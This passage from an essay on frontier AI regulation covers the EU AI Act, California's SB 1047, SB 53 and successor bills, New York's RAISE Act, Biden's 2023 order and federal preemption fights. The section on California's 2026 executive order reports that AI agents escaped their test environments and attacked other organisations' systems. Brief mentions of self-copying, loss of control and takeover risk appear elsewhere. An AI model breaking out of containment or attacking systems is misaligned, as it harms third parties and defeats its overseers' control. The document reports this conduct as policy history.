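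Four months later the Commission proposed a delay for the high-risk uses. Its reasons were partly practical, since the bodies writing the technical standards were late and companies could not easily comply without them. But the proposal also came after months of pressure from industry and the Trump administration. In 2026 Parliament and the member states both backed moving the date from August 2026 to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and policing, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI inside products such as medical devices.

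The proposal delayed the parts of the Act that rights groups had fought for hardest, but left in force the duties for general-purpose models, which safety advocates had pressed for. Perhaps those duties survived because they bound only a few companies, most of them American and most already signatories to the code.

### An institute without a law, and a law under pressure

Britain got its institute within months because the prime minister could create it on his own, and the institute has been free to hire quickly and work closely with AI companies. The EU's AI Act took far longer and went through the European Parliament and 27 national governments, which makes it harder to undo. Its opponents have so far delayed parts of it, but even that required further legislation.

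Opponents of regulation in Britain and the EU warn that companies will withhold their models. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI that compared releases with those in the United States and found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% in Britain and 11% in the EU. Smith blames regulatory friction, but Britain had no frontier AI law, so other rules or ordinary business decisions must explain its 7%. The AI Act's frontier duties account for at most part of the four-point gap between Britain and the EU.

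Companies can still refuse to give Britain's institute access to a model, and the committee that reported in November wants Parliament to require them to provide it. The committee also wants Britain to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a global convention on AI safety. Britain would be asking other countries to accept binding limits that it has not yet put into its own law.

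## California's SB 1047 and the laws that followed it

Many leading AI companies have their headquarters in California, which can regulate them without waiting for Congress. In August 2024 its legislature passed Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), which would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to take precautions against catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Exactly a year later he signed a milder law, SB 53. In September 2026 he asked his officials how to bring back much of what he had rejected.

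### The drafters and their bill

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco who has since been elected to Congress, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. In California, outside groups that help write a bill and lobby for it are called sponsors. SB 1047 had three: the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, the youth organisation Encode Justice (now Encode), and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns against concentrated economic power.

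Advocates helped write the bill in Sacramento, rather than asking officials to change a draft as they had in Brussels, and their own interests came under scrutiny. Dan Hendrycks, head of the Center for AI Safety, had co-founded a company that tests AI systems, and opponents complained that a law requiring audits could make him rich. He gave up his stake that July.

Wiener presented the bill as modest. According to ASIS's *California’s Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*, he called it a "commonsense measure" that would codify commitments the large companies had already made.

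The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model only if its training used more than 10²⁶ operations and the computing cost more than $100 million. The computing threshold was ten times the one in the EU's AI Act. A company that fine-tuned a covered model, by training it further, took on the same duties if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spent more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could change the computing thresholds, but the dollar amounts could change only with inflation.

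The bill required developers to guard against "critical harm", which meant mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The term also covered harm on that scale caused by a model acting with little human oversight, if the same act by a person would be a serious crime. None of these harms depends on the disputed argument that AI agents will seek power, although Thorstad describes the bill as aimed largely at hypothesised existential risks.

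The bill required the developer, before training began, to protect the model against theft, be able to halt training and shut down every copy it controlled, and write a safety plan specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it. The developer would also have to test the model before release, and could not release it if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. From 2026, an independent auditor would check compliance every year, and the developer would publish the audit with sensitive parts removed. The developer would also have to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours.

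If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model at the $100 million threshold, those limits were $10 million and $30 million. The attorney general could also seek damages, or ask a court to stop a violation before it caused harm. A court would decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care partly by comparing its precautions with those of companies with similarly powerful models, so a careful company would have raised the legal standard for its rivals.

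The bill would have protected employees, contractors and unpaid advisers who told the authorities that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the company had broken no law. This would have closed the gap that "A Right to Warn" had criticized that June.

### Amendments, allies and opponents

The Senate first passed the bill in May 2024 by 32 votes to 1. Opposition grew over the summer even as Wiener made concessions. The largest came in August, after Anthropic asked for changes. Legislators replaced a proposed regulatory agency with a nine-member Board of Frontier Models (Engadget, *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*). They also removed the threat of perjury charges against developers who lied to the state, and limited fines to cases of actual harm or imminent danger.

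Dario Amodei then wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. OpenAI opposed it the same week, arguing that the federal government should set the rules and that the bill might drive engineers out of California. Google and Meta also objected. Elon Musk supported the bill, although it would have applied to his own company, xAI, as did Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and more than a hundred current and former employees of the leading AI companies.

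SB 1047 would have bound all these companies equally if they did business in California, even if their headquarters were elsewhere. If competition with one another had been their main reason for not slowing down, OpenAI, Google and Meta should have welcomed the bill. It seems more likely that they opposed it because they did not want the legal liability, though they could also have feared foreign rivals that California could not regulate.

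The investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator led Silicon Valley's campaign against the bill. Critics told founders that they could go to prison for failing to predict how others would misuse their models. Early drafts did allow perjury charges, but only for lying to the state, and hardly any start-up could afford the $100 million training runs that the bill covered.

Wiener's fellow Democrats in Congress did the bill at least as much damage. In August, eight of them from California, led by Zoe Lofgren, asked Newsom to veto it if it passed. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, called it "well-intentioned but ill informed". Her statement made it politically easier for other Democrats to oppose a bill that Hinton and Bengio supported.

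Most polls showed support for the bill, but the results depended heavily on how the question was worded. The AI Policy Institute, which supports regulation, found 59% of Californians in favour in July and 70% in late August. The California Chamber of Commerce found only 28% in favour, after telling respondents that small start-ups might have to pay tens of millions of dollars for disobeying "state bureaucrats". Probably few respondents had heard of the bill before a pollster described it.

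The Assembly passed SB 1047 by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate approved the amended text by 30 to 9, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house. The Senate vote met that threshold, but the Assembly vote fell six short, and the legislature had not overridden a governor in more than forty years.

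### Open models, start-ups and the question of size

Meta and many academics worried most about open models, which anyone can download and alter. A developer cannot shut down a copy on someone else's computer, and that person can remove its safeguards. The amendments addressed part of this objection by limiting the shutdown rule to copies under the developer's control and making a company that spent enough on fine-tuning responsible for the result.

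SB 1047 required the original developer to take reasonable care that altered copies of its model did not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This might have ruled out open release of a model that could really help someone build a biological weapon, which supporters thought was right. No open model was affected at the time, since Meta's largest, Llama 3.1, had taken about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train, well under half the bill's threshold. Start-ups had less to fear from the bill's duties than from the chance that Meta would eventually stop giving them free models to build on.

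Newsom's main objection to the bill was that it regulated models by size. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) argued that regulating only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and so applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions".

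His first point has held up fairly well. Earlier that month OpenAI had released o1, which relied on longer reasoning rather than greater size, and in December the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model and said its final training run had cost under $6 million. SB 1047 could not easily have adapted, because it fixed the $100 million minimum in statute. However, this is a reason to cover more models, and it doesn't justify leaving the largest ones without rules.

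The second point is weaker. The duties fell on the company that trained the model, so a bakery using a chatbot to take orders would have had no obligations under the bill. The EU had started with rules based on use and had to add duties for developers. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Mowshowitz objected that most of the supposedly stringent standards only required developers to have, publish and follow a safety policy. Senator Wiener's office complained that the governor had criticised the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough.

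The governor agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, and he rejected the argument that only Washington should act. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) counts 17 other AI bills that he signed in the month before the veto, so he had no general objection to regulating the industry. Those bills dealt mainly with harms that had already appeared, such as deepfakes. SB 1047 would have put costs on the state's most valuable industry to prevent a harm nobody had yet seen. It is difficult to know how much his own ambitions influenced the veto, but Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, describes him as a likely candidate for president in 2028.

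### From liability to disclosure

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that he had recruited experts to help the state write safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024). The computer scientists Fei-Fei Li and Jennifer Chayes and the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar led the group. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047. Their June 2025 report recommended that companies disclose more about their safety practices, report incidents and protect whistleblowers.

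GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), which Cuéllar co-wrote, explains the reasoning as a response to an "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may lock in rules that don't work, but one that waits may act too late. On this reasoning, the state should let companies design their own precautions, make them publish the evidence, and use it to write better rules later.

Wiener turned these recommendations into SB 53. Under SB 1047, a company that followed a bad safety plan could still have been liable for failing to take reasonable care. SB 53 requires companies to publish a safety plan and follow it, but sets no standard for the plan's quality. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that it is legally unclear what counts as a company breaking its own plan. A company with a vague plan is therefore less likely to be fined than one with precise commitments.

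| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing | Models above 10²⁶ operations; main duties only for companies with revenue above $500 million a year |
| Safety plan | Must meet a standard of reasonable care | Company sets its own standard and must follow it |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban |
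| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut down every copy it controls | No requirement |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Largest fines | 10% of the cost of training computing, then 30% | $1 million per violation |
| Whistleblowers protected | Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | Employees who work on catastrophic risks |

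Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same computing threshold as SB 1047 and adds a test of company size, so the use of size cannot have been what made the earlier bill unacceptable to him. SB 53 dropped SB 1047's liability provisions, audits and shutdown rule.

The companies fought SB 53 much less. Anthropic endorsed it, and Meta called it a step in the right direction. OpenAI did not campaign openly against it but asked Newsom to accept compliance with federal or European rules instead. During the negotiations, OpenAI subpoenaed Nathan Calvin, Encode's lawyer, for his private messages about the bill. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was funding its critics, while Calvin called the subpoena intimidation.

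The companies could be more relaxed about SB 53 because it required little they were not already doing. Most had promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, and several had just signed the European code of practice. SB 53 is binding, and advocates helped to write it, but it has probably changed the companies' conduct only slightly. Its main effect is that they can no longer quietly drop these practices.

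New York followed in December 2025 with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, sponsored by Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes. Like SB 1047, the version the legislature passed in June would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a weaker version nearly identical to SB 53. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that the final law is still stricter in two ways: companies must report incidents within 72 hours, and fines for repeat violations can reach $3 million.

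### Newsom reverses course

Lau and colleagues reported that Newsom signed two bills on outside auditing in early September 2026. SB 813 lets the state certify "independent verification organisations", which assess AI systems for safety. AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register with the state and meet standards of independence. But Moses (2026) points out in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor. A company that submits to an audit under SB 813 can only hope the audit will count in its favour if someone later sues.

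Illinois went further in July with SB 315. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) describes the law, which requires large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. SB 1047 would have required audits two years earlier.

By then AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out of their test environments and attacked other organisations' systems. On 18 September Governor Newsom signed *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which cites those attacks and apparent attempts to make biological weapons with AI. It gave officials until 16 November to advise on placing independent verifiers inside the companies, requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, and widening the definition of a reportable incident. Kuang noted that Newsom's veto of SB 1047 had blocked some of the same measures two years earlier.

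Their report went beyond SB 1047. The vetoed bill would have left each company to write its own safety plan and decide when to shut a model down. Under the new proposals, the state would set minimum standards and could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Independent testers would follow each model through training, development and release. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human input.

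Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) argued in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that the states were now the best hope for fast action. They reported that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra had promised to work with the legislature on the recommendations from January.

### A defeat with a long afterlife

On an optimistic reading, the veto led to something better. Newsom had promised to work on an alternative and did so within a year, and three states now have frontier AI laws. The work on SB 1047 also produced experienced drafters and a list of measures that officials could use when needed. Encode sponsored the bill in 2024 and now sponsors its successors.

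In 2026, Newsom wanted to bring back the measures he had blocked in 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers to notify the attorney general within 72 hours if a model acted on its own in a way that raised the risk of critical harm. SB 53 counts a loss of control as a critical incident mainly when someone is killed or injured, so the executive order called for a wider definition after the break-ins. SB 1047 would also have required annual audits starting in 2026. Nobody can know whether an auditor would have noticed OpenAI's poor monitoring in time, and the companies might have delayed the law in court. Still, California lost two years in which it could have learned how such rules work.

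The veto was therefore a defeat, and SB 53 did not make up for it. Visible harm revived the lost provisions, just as it had influenced ministers in Britain. Advocates can take credit for having the provisions ready.

On 7 December 2026, Californian legislators introduced two bills based on the November proposals. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes AB 1, under which state-assigned evaluators would oversee large developers and the state could suspend a model's training, use or release. In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the bill as bringing SB 53 closer to what it should have been from the start.

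SB 27 is more radical, because it would slow development directly. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, who advised one of the bill's sponsors, explain in *Analyzing SB 27* (2026) that it would limit the share of computing that the biggest developers may use for frontier research and make them wait before using a new model to automate that research. Both limits would begin on 1 April 2027. California's laws normally take effect the January after they pass, and Moses notes that an earlier start usually needs a two-thirds vote. Two-thirds of the Assembly is 54 votes, and SB 1047 won 48 there.

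## Washington from 2020 to 2025: fellowships, expert advice and a revoked order

California's laws matter so much because Congress passed no law on frontier AI between 2020 and 2025. AI safety advocates did try to influence federal policy, and their main donor paid for think tanks and for specialists in congressional offices. In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that closely followed some of the researchers' recommendations, but it was revoked less than fifteen months later.

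### Think tanks and fellows

The biggest early grant went to Georgetown University. Open Philanthropy recommended $55 million over five years to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), according to Good Ventures' *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. Good Ventures is the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder, and his wife, Cari Tuna. The couple supply most of Open Philanthropy's money. CSET's first director, Jason Matheny, had run the US intelligence services' research agency. The centre offered nonpartisan analysis of technology and national security, and did not campaign about superintelligence.

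Open Philanthropy later gave CSET another $42 million, bringing the center's funding for 2019 to 2025 to more than $100 million. By then CSET had more than 50 full-time staff and had published over 120 reports. Its former employees were working in Congress, the National Security Council and the White House science office. One of them, Ben Buchanan, became the White House's special adviser on AI.

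Matheny also worked in the Biden White House, and in 2022 became head of RAND, a large research organisation that has advised the US military since the 1940s. Open Philanthropy gave him $5.5 million to spend at his discretion, and he used it to start a technology policy training programme and a research fund. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023) records another $10.5 million in October 2023. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* lists a further $2.5 million in May 2025, which brings the total of published gifts to RAND to $32 million.

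Fellowships put people inside the government. The Horizon Institute for Public Service gives specialists in AI and biotechnology about ten weeks of part-time training and helps them find a post in a congressional office, an agency or a think tank. It pays them for the year or two they work there. Most earned $105,000 a year in 2023, far less than AI companies paid, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023).

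Open Philanthropy provided almost $3 million for Horizon's first class of fellows, in 2022. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which compiles tax filings, shows $30.1 million in grants to the institute from 2022 to 2024, including $11.8 million from Good Ventures. By January 2026, the fellowship had placed more than 100 experts, according to a job advertisement on Mediabistro.

Other groups met legislators directly. *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) described several that had appeared within a few months. The AI Policy Institute, whose polls later featured in the fight over SB 1047, had met two dozen lawmakers soon after its launch that August. The Center for AI Safety had just registered its first federal lobbyist. Matsakis put Open Philanthropy's spending on preventing harm from future AI at more than $330 million, though that covers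 all its work on the subject, including technical research.

### The press accounts and the fellowships' reply

In October 2023 Politico published an investigation into what it called a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023), a summary of the investigation, reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Washington. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, relied on three senators to help him write AI legislation, and each had one of these fellows on staff. So did Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing to license AI developers, and his fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked in the defence, state and homeland security departments and on two of the committees that would handle AI bills.

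The arrangement was legal, since a 1970 law lets nonprofits pay people who work in government. But the donor, Open Philanthropy, had funded OpenAI and had close personal ties to Anthropic's founders, so critics objected that it had an interest in the outcome. They also feared that fellows would steer Congress towards distant dangers and away from rules that would restrain the companies immediately. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argued that it was improper for fellows to work on policies in which their funder had an interest, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

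Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, replied in the Chronicle interview that Open Philanthropy had been hands-off from the start. He said Horizon took no policy positions and refused money from donors who wanted particular policies. Fellows and their hosts chose the work, and one fellow had helped run the government's free Covid test programme. He added that some former employees of the big AI companies were quite critical of them.

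Nobody produced evidence that a fellow had acted on a donor's instructions. But a donor can influence policy just by deciding which subjects get free specialists, and Open Philanthropy chose AI and biotechnology because it thought they could cause a catastrophe. The charge that the network served the AI companies is weaker, because licensing and reporting rules would have applied mainly to those companies. Critics suspected, however, that large firms wanted rules their smaller rivals could not afford to follow.

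Horizon's access to government survived the change of administration better than the policies that advocates won under Biden. According to a notice on Rutgers University's job board, Horizon has placed fellows in the White House and the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the defence department.

### What the October 2023 order required

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit. Many kinds of advocates had influenced the order, whose eight policy goals included protecting workers, privacy and civil rights. Section 4.2, the part closest to AI safety advocates' concerns, gave the Commerce Department 90 days to require reports from every company developing or intending to develop a powerful general-purpose model.

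The order required companies to tell the government about current and planned training, who held the finished model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and how they protected the training and weights from theft (Federal Register, 2023). They also had to share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm. Until official guidance appeared, these results had to include any tests of whether the model helped people make biological weapons or find and exploit software flaws, and whether it could copy itself. People who feared losing control of AI had long worried about self-copying.

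The duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. No publicly known general-purpose model had reached the higher threshold. Owners of computing clusters theoretically able to perform 10²⁰ operations a second also had to report them. At full speed, such a cluster would take about eleven and a half days to reach 10²⁶ operations. Through these reports, the government could learn where a reportable model might be trained before training began.

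Section 4.2 of the order was binding because it rested on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that allows presidents to direct industry for national defence. But it only required companies to report test results, so they could still release a model that did badly.

The evidence that advocates helped write this section is unusually good. Days before Biden signed the order, Matheny told RAND staff that their analyses had informed both the order and new export controls on AI chips. Politico later reported that RAND employees had supplied substantial written drafts, especially for section 4, though a spokesperson called the contribution initial recommendations for some provisions. The Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published a letter in which Ted Cruz, its senior Republican, pointed out that the order included all six recommendations that a RAND official had made to Congress that September.

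RAND was one of several influences. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that the president had grown more worried after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film in which an AI goes rogue. Company heads had also been urging the government to act, and in May 2023 Altman had asked a Senate committee for an agency to license powerful models. Officials who were already alarmed still needed workable measures, which RAND had prepared.

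The government announced the US AI Safety Institute during the Bletchley summit and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that writes technical standards. Congress allowed it up to $10 million, a small fraction of what its British counterpart received. Paul Christiano, who had helped develop the method of training models on human preferences while at OpenAI, became the institute's head of AI safety. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after release. The US and British institutes together tested OpenAI's o1 and a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release, but neither institute had the power to stop a release.

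### How the order fell

In his letter, Cruz accused the administration of planning to control speech through AI, and RAND of helping it censor Americans on social media. Section 4.2 sets no rules for what companies' models may say. But the accusation gave Republicans a reason unrelated to biological weapons to oppose the order, and their 2024 platform promised to repeal it.

President Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, within hours of taking office. The Trump administration's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) revoked dozens of Biden's orders at once, and opens with an attack on diversity programmes and border policy. Congress had no vote, and the White House (2025) notified the Speaker of the House in a letter two months later.

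Three weeks after the revocation, Vice President Vance told the Paris summit that he was not there to talk about AI safety, as Whittlestone recalls in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*. In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that officials had used national security as cover for censorship and regulation.

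The renamed centre was to help American companies by developing voluntary standards and opposing burdensome foreign rules. It would still test models for dangers that officials could describe as threats to national security, such as hacking and chemical and biological weapons, and look for weaknesses in Chinese models. The agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic remained in place. As in Britain, the government dropped "safety" from the name, but much of the technical work continued.

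### Why a statute would have been harder to undo

An executive order tells federal agencies how to use powers that Congress has already given them, so the next president can give different instructions. Congress can repeal a statute only by passing a new one, which usually takes 60 of 100 votes in the Senate to end debate. Republicans held 53 seats in 2025, so they would have needed at least seven Democrats to repeal a reporting law, unless they could fit the repeal into a budget bill, which can pass with a simple majority.

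A hostile president can weaken a statute by neglecting to enforce it or removing the staff who do. But under a statute, companies would still have had a legal duty that a later government could enforce. The McMahon Act of 1946 established an Atomic Energy Commission that lasted almost thirty years, under presidents of both parties.

Regulations also offered some protection. An agency that wants to withdraw a finished regulation must normally publish its reasons, invite comments and be ready to defend the decision in court. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a regulation that would have required AI companies to report every three months, but it had not finished the regulation when Biden left office. By April 2024, RAND researchers had warned that the order "could be overturned by a new president" and advised Congress to consider something more permanent, as quoted in Cruz's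 letter.

Congress had plenty of opportunities to regulate AI. In the autumn of 2023 Schumer invited technology executives, researchers and campaigners to nine private forums on AI. In a report the following May, he and other senators called for at least $32 billion a year for AI research and left most questions about rules to committees. The licensing plan proposed by Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley never came to a vote.

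A much milder bill to give the AI Safety Institute a legal basis passed the Senate Commerce Committee in July 2024. That October more than 60 companies and organisations, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, urged Congress to make the institute permanent by the end of the year. Neither chamber voted on the bill. Industry opposition cannot explain this, since much of the industry was in favour. The advocates had found sponsors and allies, but few voters knew the institute existed, and no party leader would suffer politically for letting the bill lapse.

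The order was still worth having, because the advocates had no realistic chance of passing a reporting law in 2023. California and New York later wrote the order's 10²⁶ threshold into state laws, which a president cannot revoke.

### The fight over state laws

With the federal order gone, the states became the main source of AI rules, and the industry and its allies in Congress tried to stop them. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed, by one vote, a huge budget bill with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Some members had not noticed the clause. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican from Georgia, said afterwards that she would have voted against the bill if she had.

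Cruz rewrote the clause in the Senate so that states would risk losing federal money for broadband if they regulated AI. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, objected because her state had passed a law to protect musicians from AI imitations of their voices. She and Cruz agreed to shorten the ban to five years and exempt laws on child safety and artists' likenesses. Critics warned that another phrase in the text would undermine the exemptions, and Blackburn withdrew from the deal. In the early hours of 1 July, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the clause, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting to keep it.

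The opposition was less united than the result suggests. Cruz voted to remove his own clause once he could see that he had lost, and the outcome had been uncertain until the day before. Even so, a measure with strong support from the technology industry failed.

AI safety groups campaigned against the clause, and Dario Amodei criticised it in *The New York Times*, but they were a small part of the opposition. Forty state attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress, as did 17 Republican governors and more than 260 state legislators. Parents' groups, trade unions, musicians and Steve Bannon also opposed it. Most opponents wanted to protect existing laws on deepfakes, children, privacy or consumer fraud, or the right of states to govern themselves. Hardly any state had a law on frontier models at the time.

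Frontier safety still benefited, because SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both became law later that year, and a ban on enforcement would probably have made them useless. The vote suggests that advocates can win when their interests coincide with those of groups that have more members and voters behind them. This was also the easiest kind of fight for such a coalition, because its members could oppose the clause for different reasons. Agreeing on what a federal law should require would have been much harder.

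In November supporters of preemption tried to add it to the annual defence bill, but opponents in both parties kept it out again. On 11 December Trump instead signed an order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). In it he argues that differing state laws make compliance harder, especially for start-ups. He also objects that some laws force "ideological bias" into models, citing a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, and that some apply beyond the state's borders.

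In the order, Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered too burdensome. States with laws on the list could lose some broadband money. Trump also asked his advisers to draft a federal law to replace state rules. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law, so SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 as planned. Like Biden, Trump relied on an order that a later president could revoke, because Congress had not passed a law.

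### Does expert advice still work?

The revocation led some advocates to question the method of advising officials. Leicht argues in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This* that the victories of 2023 depended on a brief period when politicians knew they were ignorant about AI. Politicians badly wanted an explanation, good explanations were rare, and the experts who could provide them also supplied warnings and policies. Rishi Sunak is Leicht's main example. By 2025 most politicians had heard plenty about AI and believed they understood it.

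The experts had also lost their neutrality. Anyone could look up which side a scientist had taken on SB 1047, and Republicans associated AI safety with Biden. Leicht thinks the movement had no other source of strength, because voters approved of safety rules without caring much about them and Democrats were not committed enough to the cause to defend it. Safety was therefore "Dem-coded enough to suffer political retaliation" but did not benefit when Democrats won.

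Inexpensive measures that attract little attention can pass with votes from both parties. But rules that might slow American companies in a race with China are expensive and widely noticed, so either party can gain by attacking them. Leicht warned that calling the same demands "AI security" would fool nobody. If advocates wanted Republican support, they would have to give up some of their demands.

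Cruz's letter supports Leicht on the loss of neutrality, because Cruz treated RAND's connections as proof of bad faith. The briefings in Britain suggest otherwise, because most of the legislators ControlAI met in 2024 and 2025 knew little about AI and many were open to persuasion. These findings are consistent if advocates had lost the chance to be first with presidents and ministers but not with ordinary legislators.

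Leicht also advised against joining fights over state laws and allying with people who oppose AI for other reasons, because their unpopular ideas would damage the movement's reputation. The Senate vote that July is evidence against applying this advice strictly. Without the broad alliance that opposed it, the clause might have survived and blocked the state laws.

### Researchers, advocates and lobbyists

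Others think the advice never reached enough people. Jason Green-Lowe ran the Center for AI Policy, a ten-person group that lobbied Congress for binding safety rules. In 2025, as the group was running out of money, he used staff pages and LinkedIn to count the people working on AI governance in the United States. He found the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, about 3.6 researchers for each advocate.

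Green-Lowe considers this ratio backwards, because research helps only by making advocates more effective and is of little use when there are few advocates. He compares the field to a building site with more surveyors than carpenters. He also estimates how much attention Congress can give each AI proposal. A staff member who works 3,000 hours a year may cover six areas of policy, which leaves 500 hours for technology. If those hours are divided among 20 topics, AI gets 25 hours, and each of the 25 AI proposals in circulation gets one hour a year. He concludes that staff won't spend that hour reading a long paper unless someone has persuaded them to.

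Green-Lowe's count is rough, since he judged people's work from short biographies and has not published the list. Many researchers also brief officials, so he assumed that they spend a tenth of their time on advocacy and do it half as well as professionals. That still leaves nearly three researchers for each advocate. He had an obvious interest in the conclusion, because the major AI safety donors had turned down his group.

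The October 2023 order partly undercuts Green-Lowe's argument. It drew on recommendations that RAND researchers had worked out in detail, and its computing threshold also came from research. But RAND also had the contacts to deliver its ideas, so counting its staff only as researchers misses part of what they did. Green-Lowe's argument applies better to Congress, where the bill to protect the institute needed someone to keep pressing for a vote.

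American tax law also helps explain the imbalance. Private foundations may not pay for lobbying and charities may do only a limited amount, but both can fund research freely. Donors can fund lobbying through other kinds of organisation, but they lose the tax deduction. Some donors also feared that clumsy advocacy would make AI safety a partisan issue, which it became anyway.

*The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 essay, claims that companies and governments are failing to adopt precautions that researchers already understand. Of 1,534 written submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI, only one mentioned "takeover", and fewer than 1% explicitly mentioned existential risk. The essay blames donors who treat a second meeting with the same official as wasteful duplication, even though people usually change their minds only after hearing the same thing from several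 sources. It also blames advocates who discuss extinction in private but leave it out of their public documents.

The essay's author runs a think tank that does this kind of outreach, and admits the conflict of interest. He counts about 40 members of Congress (7%) who had publicly discussed AGI or loss of control by 2026, up from a handful in early 2023. That growth could support his case for outreach, but more capable models could equally explain it, since they gave legislators a reason to talk about AI whether or not an advocate had visited them.

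Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, raises a stronger objection. He takes superintelligence fairly seriously but expects that acting hastily would lock in bad rules, and he doubts that the government is competent or disinterested enough to write good ones. The essay concedes that the disagreement depends largely on how likely a catastrophe is. If the chance of an AI takeover is close to even, as its author believes, almost any delay in acting is worse than a bad rule, but someone who puts the chance at 1% can reasonably prefer to wait for better research.

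Industry had a larger presence in Washington, although the sums are hard to compare. Lazzaro reported that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft disclosed nearly $69 million in federal lobbying in 2022 alone, but that total covered every subject they lobbied on, from taxes to antitrust. Specialist AI companies spent much less. For 2024, OpenAI disclosed $1.76 million, up from $260,000 the year before, and Anthropic disclosed $720,000. That year, 648 organisations reported lobbying on AI, up from 458 in 2023.

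On the advocates' side, CSET, RAND and Horizon together received more than $160 million over about six years. That money paid for reports and salaries, while the companies' money paid people to follow particular bills and press for votes. Green-Lowe cited 299 corporate lobbyists. He admitted that their number is a poor measure of influence, but argued that a bill could not move forward for months without at least one of them noticing. Lobbying disclosures leave out most advertising, public relations and campaign donations, including donations to the super PACs that the industry began to fund in 2025.

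### Policies that serve other goals

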